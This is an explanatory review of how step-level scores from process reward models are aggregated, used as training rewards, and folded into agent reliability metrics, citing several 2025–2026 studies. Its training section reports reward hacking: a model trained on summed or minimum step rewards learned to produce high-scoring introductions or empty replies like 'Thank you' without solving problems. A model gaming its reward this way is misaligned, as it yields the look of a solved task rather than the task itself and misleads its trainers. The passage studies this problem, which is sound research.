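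More recent comparisons have also mostly found small differences. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that switching between product, minimum and average scoring had little effect on mean accuracy. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), using only the last step's score gave results within about one percentage point of those from the product. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tried five rules on problems involving images, and the geometric mean was best or close to best.

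The differences are small partly because several of the solutions often reach the right answer, so two rules can choose different solutions and both be right. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared the product with the geometric mean on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, using a scorer from Alibaba's Qwen team. The two rules chose different solutions on 216 problems, but on 149 of those both solutions had the right answer. Across all 500 problems, the product picked a right answer on 372 and the geometric mean on 369.

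Zheng found a clearer difference in how easily each rule's choice of solution changes. For each problem, Zheng deleted a step from one of 32 solutions and replaced another solution with the shortened copy. Averaged over seven scorers and two benchmarks, the choice changed about 10 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean or the minimum, and 13 points more often than under the last-step rule. With the Qwen scorer, the product and the geometric mean differed by only one or two points, which could be due to chance. The new choice was not necessarily worse than the original.

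Deleting a step can raise the product because every score below 1 lowers it. Four steps at 0.9 have a product of 0.66, and removing one raises it to 0.73, while the geometric mean and the minimum stay at 0.9. Product scoring can therefore rank a solution higher because a step is missing. Penalising length is correct in a chain of real components, but the number of steps in a written solution depends partly on where the writer starts a new line. With exact probabilities, splitting a step in two would leave the product unchanged, because the two new scores would multiply to the old one. If a scorer gives about 0.9 to any plausible step, long or short, splitting a step lowers the product.

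### What the step scores mean

The best rule also depends on how the scorer was trained. People can label each step as correct or incorrect. To save the cost of labelling, many researchers instead have a model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. A scorer trained on these counts estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step.

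Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, and another has 0.7 for all three steps. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, the second solution is better by both the product (0.343 against 0.333) and the minimum. If each score is instead the chance that the solution will eventually succeed, the first is better because its final score is higher. Its early scores were low because the hard part was still ahead. The final score already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying all three would count the same uncertainty three times.

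Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave this explanation and compared the rules on seven benchmarks. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the table shows the average percentage of correct answers for four of their eleven scorers:

| Scorer | Source of the step labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
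| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Eventual success | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Eventual success, where a judging model agreed | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Labels for whole solutions | 58.9 | 62.0 | 63.0 |

The first two rows fit the explanation, but the full results fit it less consistently. Four of the scorers learned from eventual success alone, and the last-step rule had the highest average for only one of them. It did especially badly on MMLU STEM, a set of science and maths questions. Without that benchmark, it has the highest average for three of the four, though sometimes narrowly. When a larger model wrote the solutions, the last-step rule did not have the highest seven-benchmark average for any of the four.

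The choice of scorer mattered more than the choice of rule. A simple majority vote among the eight answers got 66.2 percent, and three of the four scorers in the table fell below that under every rule. For four of the scorers that Zhang and colleagues examined, the minimum and last-step rules also gave the same score in more than 40 percent of solutions, because the lowest score fell on the last step.

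These experiments grade only final answers, so they don't show which rule is best at detecting a faulty chain. A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, and a rule that rejects it may lose a point even though the reasoning is faulty. Most of the scorers that Zhang and colleagues tested caught the faulty step in such solutions less than half the time. *PRISM* (2026) judges the steps and the answer separately. It averages the verdicts on the steps, but keeps the overall score below 0.3 if the verifier considers the final answer wrong and at 0.5 or more if it considers the answer right.

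Imperfect labels can also make low scores less trustworthy than high ones. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that when steps were labelled by whether solutions continued from them eventually succeeded, rules that emphasise high scores worked better than the minimum or the product. If the model that finishes the solutions often makes mistakes, a good step can get a low score, and a weakest-link rule gives that mistaken score the most influence.

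Some researchers match the rule to the type of score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores if the scorer classifies each step as right or wrong, and takes the minimum if the scorer outputs other numbers. This avoids multiplying scores that aren't probabilities. If scores can be negative, for example, two bad steps at −0.5 have a product of +0.25, which is higher than either score.

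### The minimum as a training signal

Step scores can also serve as rewards for training a model to reason. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Suppose three introductory steps each earn 0.8, and a wrong calculation then earns −0.5. The first step gets a credit of 1.9, so training encourages it even though the solution failed. If the credit is instead the minimum of those rewards, the first step gets −0.5.

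Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and testing it on five maths benchmarks:

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 training steps | about 30% |
| Checked final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score | 49.3% |
| Minimum step score, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

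Training with the sum collapsed after 25 steps. The model learned to write high-scoring introductory thoughts without solving the problem. Training with the minimum delayed this kind of cheating but didn't prevent it. After about 270 steps, the model got high scores with irrelevant or empty replies, such as "Thank you." Adding checked answers for some problems prevented this.

The minimum has a large advantage over the sum, but the last row's four-point lead over the row above it comes entirely from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. On the other four benchmarks, those two rows differ by less than a point on average. The experiment also doesn't show that a minimum estimates reliability well. A sum is easy to exploit because it grows with every extra step that earns a positive reward, and the researchers did not compare the minimum with an average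 or a product in training.

### A profile of twelve measures

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure an agent in twelve ways, grouped under four headings:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same (four measures).
- Robustness: how well the agent copes with tool faults, changes in data formats and reworded instructions (three measures).
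- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results (three measures).
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does (two measures).

These measures don't measure the probability of success, so they can't be used in the product rule. For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 0.64.

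The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Only eight of the twelve measures affect it, because predictability is represented by a single measure and safety is excluded. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that causes the most severe kind of harm on 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99. If that agent scored 0.80 on the other three, including safety would raise its overall score to 0.85.

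Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, with five runs of each. The overall score, which is an average, improved only slightly over that time. The match between confidence and accuracy improved noticeably, but the consistency of outcomes was still low. A developer who saw only the overall score would not know which problem remained. Rabanser and colleagues call their choice of measures and weights subjective and advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application. The results come from two benchmarks, so they don't establish whether the overall score predicts failures in real use.

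*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same four headings and adds recoverability and governability for systems that keep a memory or act on the outside world. A longer list makes an overall average harder to interpret because each heading counts for less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could instead require an agent to reach minimum levels of consistency and safety before it goes into service. The agent would have to meet both, so a high consistency score could not make up for a low safety score.
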